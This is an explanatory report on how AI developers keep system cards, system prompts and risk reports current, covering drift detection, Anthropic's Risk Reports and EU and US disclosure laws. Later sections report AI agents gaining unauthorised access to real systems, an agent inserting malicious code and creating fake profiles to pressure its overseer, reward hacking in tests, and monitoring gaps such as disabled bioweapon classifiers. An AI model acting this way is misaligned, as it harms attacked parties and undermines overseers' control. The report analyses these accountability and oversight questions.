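Much of this research is about catching providers who swap models to save money. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from drift, in which a provider changes the configuration behind a snapshot name but still considers it the same model. Drift is harder to judge because some variation is innocent. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers use different, undocumented settings for randomness, repetition and default system prompts. These settings tend to shift all of a model's answers a little, whereas secretly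 sending some requests to a cheaper model produces a few very unusual answers. The paper's test uses this difference to tell secret substitution from honest variation in settings.

Even a very sensitive test can miss the changes most relevant to safety. A classifier that intervenes only on questions about biology will probably have no effect on the reply to a test prompt like "x". Fable 5's hidden safeguard was supposed to affect so little traffic that random harmless requests would almost never have set it off. And when a test detects a change, it doesn't show whether the provider retrained the model or replaced some hardware. These methods are best used as cheap checks for deciding when to repeat the proper safety tests.

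### Permission and materials for repeating a test

Repeating a safety test may break the provider's rules. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit access "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to build competing products, and the researchers think these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking too.

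That reading is broad for five of the six. The researchers' main example is Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, reportedly in part over concerns about benchmarking. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against relying on the company's goodwill. The researchers propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider.

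Providers can also make testing harder through technical changes. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out the one-token test there. Chauvin and colleagues could still run the test on OpenAI's own API, and there is no evidence that OpenAI was trying to stop them. A provider that wanted to evade monitoring could learn to recognise the test requests and give them the old answers, although it would risk embarrassment if caught.

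Knowing exactly which snapshot a company tested is of limited use to an outsider who can't run the same test on it, even with permission. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Only IBM had published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation, and none of the 13 had done so for tests of their safeguards.

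The index also supports the scorecard's findings about versions. All 13 companies published a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had no public protocol for naming and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that the lack of a protocol makes it hard for businesses building on a model to be sure they are using the right version.

The average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall probably reflects changes in the index, since 55 of the 100 questions were new, others were stricter, and the sample included companies it hadn't scored before. But some companies also disclosed less. Meta, for instance, published a technical report for Llama 2 that listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it considered, but published neither a technical report nor a similar list for Llama 4. The index covers the companies' main models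 as of May 2025, so it doesn't reflect the longer cards and dated updates that some companies have published since.

### Three triggers for an update

Providers currently have wide discretion over which changes to disclose. Abraham and Bucknall argue that laws and codes of practice encourage this by using terms such as "material change" without defining them in terms of a model's behaviour. They propose three kinds of trigger instead, each with its own obligation.

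| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough change in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | A large enough shift in the model's answers to a broad set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, router, tools, search components, computing budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Record and disclose the change within a fixed period |

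The component trigger would have made the most difference in the cases described so far. It would have required Anthropic to record its change to Fable 5's safeguard even if no test score changed. The drift trigger might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, if the prompts included conversations where the flattery would show.

That condition points to the main objection, which the researchers raise themselves. If providers know which prompts count, they can keep the model's answers to those prompts steady while its behaviour changes elsewhere. This can happen without bad faith, because engineers naturally pay attention to tests that create work for them. The researchers suggest changing the test sets regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret prompts. They expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it.

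The component trigger avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on a test score. But outsiders usually can't see a provider's classifiers or routing rules, so they can't tell when an entry is missing. The trigger could also produce very long logs. If a provider adjusts its classifiers every few days, customers will need a way to find the entries that matter. The other two triggers could help by showing which adjustments changed the model's behaviour.

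Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and leave open how to set them. They expect providers to resist because of the extra cost, greater exposure to audits and loss of flexibility. A low threshold for the capability trigger would be particularly expensive because it would require more full safety evaluations, which can take weeks of work. A high threshold would let a provider make small changes that add up to a large one without triggering an evaluation, unless the rules compare each new version with the last one that was fully evaluated.

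All three triggers depend on changes to the system, so none would require a developer to revise a card when a benchmark turns out to be faulty, as happened with SWE-bench Pro, or when someone finds a new way past the safeguards of an unchanged model. Those cases need a separate trigger based on new evidence about the model.

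## System prompts: what a deployed model is told to say about itself

The simplest way to find out which model is answering in a chatbot is to ask it. Whether the answer is right depends largely on the system prompt, which users seldom see. A developer can rewrite this prompt in minutes without retraining the model, but the text stays the same until someone does.

### Why a model may not know what it is

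A model learns from text that existed before its release, which contains a lot about older models and competitors' products but little or nothing about the finished model. Further training can teach the model to give its name as "Claude" or "Grok", but a price or a successor's name that the developer chooses later has to come from the system prompt or a search.

In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison asked Claude Opus 4 what model it was through the API, where Anthropic's prompt for its chat apps doesn't apply. It answered accurately that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, but didn't give the version, which a user would need to know which system card to read.

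*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) includes a larger test, also through APIs, of four reasoning models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but never their exact model name. Two of the six failures were refusals, and in another, o4-mini answered that it was Claude Instant, an Anthropic model. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason before they answer, did not clearly recognize their own identity.

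Some models also misidentify their developer. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named another organisation as their developer. In *STEMMA* (2026), an adversarial test of the same weakness, most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Ordinary users, who aren't trying to cause these errors, probably see fewer of them.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) also describes models that claim another model's abilities or send users to another service's documentation. The figures above cover only names, so they don't show how often models misstate what they can do.

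### What Anthropic and xAI write into their prompts

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its chat apps in August 2024. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, noted that the company promised to keep them up to date. xAI followed in May 2025, after what it called an "unauthorized" change led its chatbot Grok to bring up white genocide, unprompted, in replies on X. xAI put the prompts on GitHub and said it would publish them there from then on, according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*.

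Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is the Indonesian edition of a page that gives the prompts themselves in English. It has three versions, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. In the latest, Anthropic supplies facts about its products in several ways:

| Fact | How the model gets it |
|---|---|
| Its own name | Written in |
| Other current models and their API identifiers | Written in |
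| Knowledge cutoff | Written in, as the end of May 2026 |
| Current date and time | A placeholder that software fills in |
| Apps, settings and features | Written in |
| The June suspension of Fable 5 | Written in, with a link to Anthropic's statement |
| Details of Claude Tag, a version of Claude for Slack | A short description, plus documentation the model can search |
| Prices and message limits | A link to the support site, for the user to follow |

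A system prompt can fairly safely state the model's own name and knowledge cutoff, because these normally stay the same for as long as the model is in use, but a list of other models goes out of date with every launch.

xAI uses a different method for some features. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), a Chinese repost of xAI's files, includes the prompt for Grok 3. The model's name is written in, but the line about searching the web has a condition attached, and the software leaves it out when search is disabled. The lines about memory work in the same way. If the same setting also controls the feature, nobody has to remember to edit the description. This doesn't help with the name, though. If xAI put a newer model behind the same prompt, the model would introduce itself as Grok 3 until someone changed that line.

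### One fact after a launch

Opus 5's knowledge ends in May, before Anthropic released the first Fable model. If a user asks which Fable model is the newest and Opus 5 doesn't search, it depends on its system prompt for the answer.

| Date in 2026 | Newest Fable model | Newest one in Opus 5's published prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
| 30 October | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1 |
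| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2 |

The published prompt was out of date for 59 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The new prompt for Fable 5.2 is dated 9 November, the same day that Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* give for the launch. Anthropic warned the model in every version that "details may have changed", so a careful answer in September would have included that warning.

Anthropic also has to make the same edit for every older model still in use. In an October 2025 copy of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Haiku 4.5 prompt listed both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 as current models. The Sonnet 4.5 prompt left out Haiku 4.5, and the Opus 4.1 prompt left out both. Users who asked the three models for a list of Claude models could have received three different answers on the same day.

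With a lookup, the prompt would contain a web address in place of the name. Anthropic would have only one page to update, but more could go wrong in the conversation. The user needs to have search turned on, and the model has to run the search and open the right page. On 9 November, the Platform release notes had the right answer. The support site, where Anthropic's prompt sends people with product questions, has its own *Release notes*. Those have no entries between 6 and 12 November and none for Fable 5.2, although Anthropic had listed the launch of Opus 5 there in July. A model that checked only this page could give an outdated answer while citing a current source.

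Sometimes the model can't perform the lookup. Anthropic tells Opus 5 that it can search the Claude Tag documentation, but two sentences later tells it that it has "no documentation access". Anthropic says it uses the published prompt in some chats with web search turned off, where the model presumably can't search the documentation. A condition like xAI's would remove the line about searching whenever search was off.

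A link can also lead to a page about a newer model. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lets the model send people who ask how Fable 5.1 differs from Mythos 5.1 to a general page about Fable. That page is now Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, while Fable 5.1 costs $10. It also still has a teaser about the June suspension saying Anthropic is "working to restore access", though Anthropic restored it on 1 July. For Fable 5, Anthropic had linked to the launch post instead, which continues to describe the right model but doesn't reflect later changes.

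### Old sentences next to new ones

When Anthropic updated the list of models in Opus 5's system prompt, it left some related text unchanged. One passage helps Opus 5 explain why it, rather than Fable, is answering a request. By November, Anthropic had added Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to this passage, but the text still described the situation as "very recent" and quoted a blog post about Fable 5. The quoted figure for how often the safeguards trigger applies to Fable 5, and the prompt has no equivalent figure for the two later models.

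The same quotation calls Opus 5 "our next-most-capable model", although Anthropic lists the newer Opus 5.5 elsewhere in the prompt. If the quotation comes from the launch post of 9 June, Anthropic must have changed either the quotation or the post, because Opus 4.8 filled this role at launch.

Another edit affects a safety claim. In July and October, Anthropic described Fable as having additional safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D", meaning research on building language models. In November, its description of Fable 5.2 mentioned only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic doesn't explain the change on the page. It may have dropped the safeguard that it had first hidden and then made visible in June, or only shortened the sentence.

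Superlatives go out of date particularly fast. The 28 May prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) includes the phrase "the newest Claude model", which stopped being true when Fable 5 came out 12 days later. Anthropic has since become more careful in places. It calls Opus 5 "a powerful model for complex challenges", which will stay true after the next launch. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) shows that in November it also changed the description of Haiku 4.5 from "the fastest model" to "a fast model".

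### Whether the published prompt is the one in use

In late November 2026, Anthropic explained on the index page of *System prompts* that it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model. Other chats, including those with web search turned on, use versions that it doesn't publish. The October copy of the page lacked this explanation, so a reader could easily have assumed that the published text applied to every chat. The dates in the table above therefore show when Anthropic updated the published version, and users with search turned on may have had newer information.

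Anthropic leaves out other material too. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork. Willison also asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions. The model described detailed rules for using the tool and attributed them to separate blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds when a feature is on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's later statement that the published text is incomplete. Willison had noted earlier, when Opus 4.7 came out, that Anthropic omits the descriptions of Claude's tools.

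xAI's record has a more serious gap. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a system prompt that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he suggested that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI's GitHub page still offers the repository as the prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. A GitHub history reliably records when someone uploaded a file, but it can't show what the chatbot was using in the meantime.

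Anthropic can publish system prompts quickly. Willison read Fable 5.1's prompt the day after the model's release. But Anthropic dates the entries itself, and outsiders can't check when the apps started using each prompt.

Anthropic generally keeps old versions on the page, although there may be gaps. In a November 2025 post, Willison quoted a passage Anthropic had added to Haiku 4.5's prompt on 19 November. When he described the Haiku 4.5 page in September 2026, he mentioned only versions from October 2025 and January 2026. The November version may no longer be on the page, or he may not have listed it.

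Changes on Anthropic's own pages have also become harder to spot. Anthropic used to put new text in bold, but the current Haiku 4.5 page marks changes only in the January 2026 version. Willison tracks changes with a public repository that checks for new prompts every day and shows the differences. He has an OpenAI model summarise them because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own prompts. He told the model to skip routine edits, such as new model names and cutoff dates, so those appear only in the full comparison.

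### Publishing a prompt and informing users

Publishing a system prompt shows how a developer has configured its chatbot. This helps people like Willison, who noticed that Anthropic had added a long section against reproducing song lyrics within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company. Most people who ask Claude for lyrics will never see that section and will learn of the rule only when the model refuses.

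A developer can also use the prompt to inform users during a conversation. The passage about requests that Fable hands over does this, at least for users who ask. So does the notice about the June suspension, in which Anthropic tells Opus 5 not to deny that it happened. Anthropic presumably added that instruction because the model's training data ends before the suspension, and a model may treat an unfamiliar event as false.

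The notice was missing from the prompt for Fable 5, the model Anthropic had suspended. A copy of Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) from 1 September contains only the launch version of 9 June, written three days before the suspension. Fable 5's knowledge ends in January, so if someone using that version in August had asked whether Anthropic had ever withdrawn the model, it would have had no information about the suspension. Anthropic had published an accurate account in Opus 5's prompt, but Fable users had little reason to look there.

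## Risk reports reissued on a schedule

Anthropic took 59 days to add Fable 5.1 to Opus 5's published prompt, and no rule required it to act sooner. But for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, the company has set itself deadlines in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It introduced the policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy used to state when Anthropic had to retest its models. Since February 2026, it has required a new risk report at least every six months.

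### The earlier rule on testing again

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 gives the earlier rule, which required a comprehensive safety evaluation if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model counted as notably more capable if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other work to draw out its abilities had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both gives a fourfold increase.

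Under this rule, Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully evaluated. This was a good feature because small upgrades counted together, which Abraham and Bucknall's capability trigger would also require.

The time limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that it once finished its evaluations three days late, and that it extended the interval to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That reason is sensible, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. But the change also shows that a voluntary deadline is a weak constraint, because the company can extend it after missing it.

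Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, three months after Opus 4, and met neither condition, but Anthropic ran some tests anyway. In simulated conversations, the new model cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. It did slightly worse on some tests of reward hacking, which means meeting the literal requirements of a task without really doing it. The rule would have let Anthropic skip these tests because it was based only on a model's capabilities, not its behavior.

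### What a Risk Report must cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced Risk Reports in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The 8 July edition requires the company to publish one every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models and practices as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It must cover every model that is publicly available on that date and any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports.

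Under these rules, the information readers rely on can be up to seven months old, because a report can be six months old before the next one replaces it, and its coverage date can be a month earlier still. Anthropic used the full 30 days for its August 2026 report, which came out on the 14th with a coverage date of 15 July. The report therefore didn't have to cover Opus 5, which had been on sale for three weeks when it was published.

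For each kind of risk, Anthropic must describe the threat, the evidence about its models, the safeguards in place, and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that remaining risk. The current policy specifies three kinds: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development (R&D). Automating R&D could speed up AI progress enough that the other dangers arrive sooner.

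The most useful rule for keeping claims current requires Anthropic to keep its practice in line with the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. For example, rud.is (2026) highlights a bug that the August report discloses. The bug affected a defence against people who use Claude's output to train a competing model. This defence rewrites some of the text that Fable 5 produces between tool uses to make it less useful for training. For a few days after Fable 5's launch, the bug made the defence less effective on one of the surfaces where people used the model. A system card written for the launch would have come too early to report this.

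Each report must also cover changes to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is Anthropic's public list of safety goals, and any goals the company missed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these goals are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that falling short would reflect poorly on it.

Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model without waiting for the next scheduled report in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models, in which case it has 30 days to publish. The fourfold figure no longer applies, so Anthropic judges what counts as "significantly". Because both rules concern a more capable or riskier model, neither requires an early report if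 Anthropic discovers that a safeguard has failed or that an existing model has attacked someone.

### Which reports have appeared

| Document | Published | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage risk report on Opus 4 and 4.1 | 2025 | Voluntary trial |
| Sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | Promise in the Opus 4.5 card |
| First Risk Report | February 2026 | New policy |
| Alignment risk update on Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | New model |
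| Second Risk Report | 14 August 2026 | Six-month deadline |

The second Risk Report was on time, with ten days to spare if the six months began on the day the policy took effect. The third is due by 14 February 2027. One interval is too few to show whether Anthropic will keep to the schedule when it is inconvenient.

In the pilot, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, and that this conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The later schedule doesn't require this second claim about future models. Stating the scope in advance lets readers know when a claim stops applying, even if nobody has written its replacement yet.

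Anthropic also corrects these reports after publication. Three days after the first version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified in the change log that its red team, which tests safeguards by trying to defeat them, had tested only one key component of the monitoring system. This is a bigger correction than most in the system cards because it weakens the evidence that Anthropic would notice a misbehaving model.

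### Who checks the reports

Experts at Anthropic draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold the company accountable. The board and the Trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway.

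An outside review is required in only two situations. The first is when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The second is when the Trust asks for one, which it has been able to do since April 2026. The Trust did not ask for a review of the August report.

Outside review can find weaknesses in a developer's argument. In its February *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated R&D as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this, even after taking into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR disagreed with the argument, so the risk could still be very low.

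The review came out in May, roughly ten weeks after the report. Until then, people who read "very low" couldn't know that METR found the case inadequate. Readers can also have trouble matching the review to the text. METR (2026) published an original review and an updated one, and wrote the updated one for a version that it expected the public report to resemble after changes. In March, METR (2026) had similarly reviewed both the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report and a revision that Anthropic sent it on 3 March. For a time, METR's latest review could therefore describe a text that the public hadn't seen. METR handled this well by publishing both reviews, listing the differences between them, and promising another if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

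For the August report, Anthropic tried a much quicker check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The model finished in 24 minutes. It wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supports, and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of an incident it had redacted entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but left the draft's problems largely unfixed for lack of time. The review is useful to readers, but Mythos 5 is itself a Claude model, so it can't give an independent opinion on whether Claude models are safe.

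### The argument behind a rating

A Risk Report's rating is the conclusion of what engineers call a safety case. A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, the argument for that claim, and the evidence behind each step. When the steps are set out, readers can see which conclusions are in doubt if a piece of evidence fails.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the August report's argument about misalignment step by step. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: the kind it knows about, an unknown kind that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, and an unknown kind that appears only in particular circumstances. For each kind, it breaks the risk into three factors:

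risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic then argues that these factors are limited. For instance, it claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment it knows about.

As an invented example of how an incident can affect the result, suppose the probability is 2%, the harm would be 1,000 units, and safeguards fail to prevent 5% of it. The risk is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.05, or 1 unit. If an incident reveals that the safeguards would fail to prevent half of the harm, the risk is 10 units, ten times what the developer thought, although the model has not changed.

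thezvi accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its factors. He also objects to Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit harm from unknown misalignment that affects many situations. If Anthropic has failed to notice such a widespread problem, he argues, it probably hasn't prevented the harm either. That seems right for any safeguard that works by spotting the problem, though access controls could still help. Anthropic itself acknowledges that several of its other claims would fail if its models did have strong covert abilities.

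A safety case that is never updated goes out of date, just as a system card does. In December 2024, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, borrowing from the self-driving car industry. A developer would attach measurable indicators to the claims in its safety case and set a limit for each indicator. If an indicator crossed its limit, the developer would have to review the claim.

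### An indicator that could have caught a missing safeguard

The August report describes a failure involving the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests.

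Anthropic published its first Risk Report during those eleven months. In August, it concluded that the report had overlooked these platforms, and it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Suppose Anthropic had attached an indicator to its claim that classifiers screen conversations with its models. The indicator is the percentage of exchanges the classifiers check, measured separately for each route by which people reach a model, and the minimum is 99%. On the first day, the figure for the contractor platforms would have been 0%. The claim would have lost its support, and so would any risk rating that relied on it. Anthropic would have had to turn the classifiers on or reconsider the rating, and could have done so nine months before the February report.

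The indicator has to be calculated separately for each route, because a company-wide percentage can hide a gap. If Anthropic's models handled 100 million exchanges a day in total, the contractors' roughly 400,000 unscreened exchanges would be only 0.4% of them, and the company-wide percentage would have stayed above the limit. The count of exchanges also has to come from a separate source, such as the servers that run the models, because the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled their logs. Calculating the indicator for each route requires a complete list of routes, and Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk at all.

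The consequences appear to have been small. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors typed, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic wrote that the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist, which is a reason to trust its remaining ratings a little less.

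Readers learned of all this about four months after the gap closed, when the next report was due. The August report corrects February's rating, but anyone who opens only the February report will still see "very low" unless Anthropic has added a note.

### What changed after the July incidents

The incidents of July 2026 gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to review what they had published. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then checked the records of its own cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July, reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases to a misconfiguration at an outside testing provider, which left the models connected to the internet.

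On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in a test where it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

The table lists what the two companies and the institute published in the following weeks.

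| Date | Document | Effect on earlier claims |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic's report of three breaches | New document |
| 3 August | Addition to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card | Existing card revised, but with tests of prompt injection |
| 4 August | AI Security Institute's report on Mythos 5 | New document by an outside group |
| 6 August | OpenAI's card for the August version of Sol | New card; relies on the July card for tests of acting beyond what the user intended |
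| 14 August | Anthropic's second Risk Report | Rating for misalignment raised from "very low" to "low" |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack | New document |
| 31 August | Anthropic's post on alignment and security | New document |
| 1 September | Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 | New card; cites increased uncertainty |
| 3 September | OpenAI's announcement of Astra | New document; includes a new test result for GPT-5.6 Sol |

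The GPT-5.6 card is the only existing document in the table that a company revised, and that revision was about a different problem. The Mythos 5 card's change log ended on 25 June and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, both before any of these disclosures.

OpenAI's new card of 6 August is the hardest to defend. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked another company, but it referred readers to tests from before the disclosure for the risk of a model going beyond its instructions. OpenAI published better evidence, Sol's 48% rate of attacking unauthorised targets, four weeks later with the next model.

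Anthropic changed a rating 15 days after it disclosed the breaches. It moved that quickly partly because a Risk Report happened to be due in August. If the breaches had come to light in September, the policy would have allowed Anthropic to wait until February to revise the rating, although it might have acted sooner.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of the cybersecurity incidents, but Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it chose "low" to reflect its uncertainty. The incidents were evidence about how well the company notices misbehaviour, although The Next Web takes Anthropic's explanation to mean that it had no new evidence. In a follow-up letter, also from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress point out that the earliest breach happened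 in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The delay in detection should weaken a safety case that relies on monitoring, and thezvi makes a similar objection.

The lawmakers also asked whether, and by what date, Anthropic would publish a full account of the three incidents, with a complete timeline and all of METR's findings. Anthropic had committed to working with METR on an independent review. Its policy sets no deadline for such a report.

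### Ratings and thresholds over time

Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 5 as "very low" and the risk from Opus 5.5, which followed in September, as "low". These are separate ratings for two models rather than a revised rating for one. The newer model may be riskier. Anthropic may also have carried over the extra caution from its August report, published between the two releases. In that case, "very low" is arguably out of date for Opus 5, because doubts about Anthropic's ability to notice misbehaviour apply to every model it runs. A customer who stayed with Opus 5 wouldn't learn this from the rating for Opus 5.5.

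Reports are also harder to compare over time when Anthropic changes a threshold. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors. Since 26 May 2026 it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a project would need. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. The same models might well have met the old threshold.

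Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. thezvi finds the wording reasonable as a main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to a weapon. He also thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a threshold when a model may be about to cross it. "Below the threshold" means something different in a document from early May than in one from June, so a reader needs the policy's version number to know which threshold applies.

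Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated R&D twice, in April and July. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic added that a model wouldn't cross the threshold if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company admits that the threshold has been difficult to define, and it has become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in its models.

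Anthropic records changes to the policy, but its lists don't always give the same information. In 2023 it promised to define the capability thresholds for the next level of danger, and the tests to warn of it, before training models at the level below. It dropped the promise in March 2025, and two months later released Opus 4 with the protections for the lower of two such levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the version history on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from the page did. In the policy's own change log, Anthropic says plainly that it decided not to keep the commitment. The website's entry for the same revision still mentions only the promise that replaced it, to reconsider all the thresholds whenever Anthropic moves to stronger safeguards.

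## Laws that require disclosures to be updated: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

Anthropic could extend its own testing deadline after missing it because the deadline was voluntary. The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require some AI developers to update their disclosures. The EU's rules on updating are the most detailed, but most updates go to a regulator or to business customers, so the public text can stay the same. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish disclosures, mainly when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one, and lets large developers decide what counts as substantial. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

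### Documentation that EU providers must keep current

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in stages, includes rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires the provider of such a model (usually its developer) to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission has published a Code of Practice with more specific commitments. Signing it is optional, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance with the Act in other ways.

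The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* sets out the Code's rules on documentation. A signatory must have the documentation ready when it puts a model on the EU market. It must revise the documentation when relevant information changes, including when it releases an updated version of the same model. It must keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

Signatories can use a standard template, the Model Documentation Form. The software company Dastra's copy of the *Model Documentation Form* has a field for the model's unique identifier and a list of the public versions that the documentation covers. This would have helped an auditor of the GPT-5 system card, because OpenAI didn't identify the model snapshot that its safety scores came from.

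However, the public doesn't normally see the completed form. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who should receive each item. Companies that build products on the model should get their items without asking. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has to request its items and may request only what it strictly needs for its work. All recipients must respect the information's confidentiality. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it.

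Business customers have the strongest rights under these rules. They are entitled to the latest version of the items meant for them, and can request any other information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, normally receiving an answer within 14 days. But the chapter sets no deadline for sending a revised version to customers who already have an old one, so customers who want to be sure theirs is current would have to keep asking.

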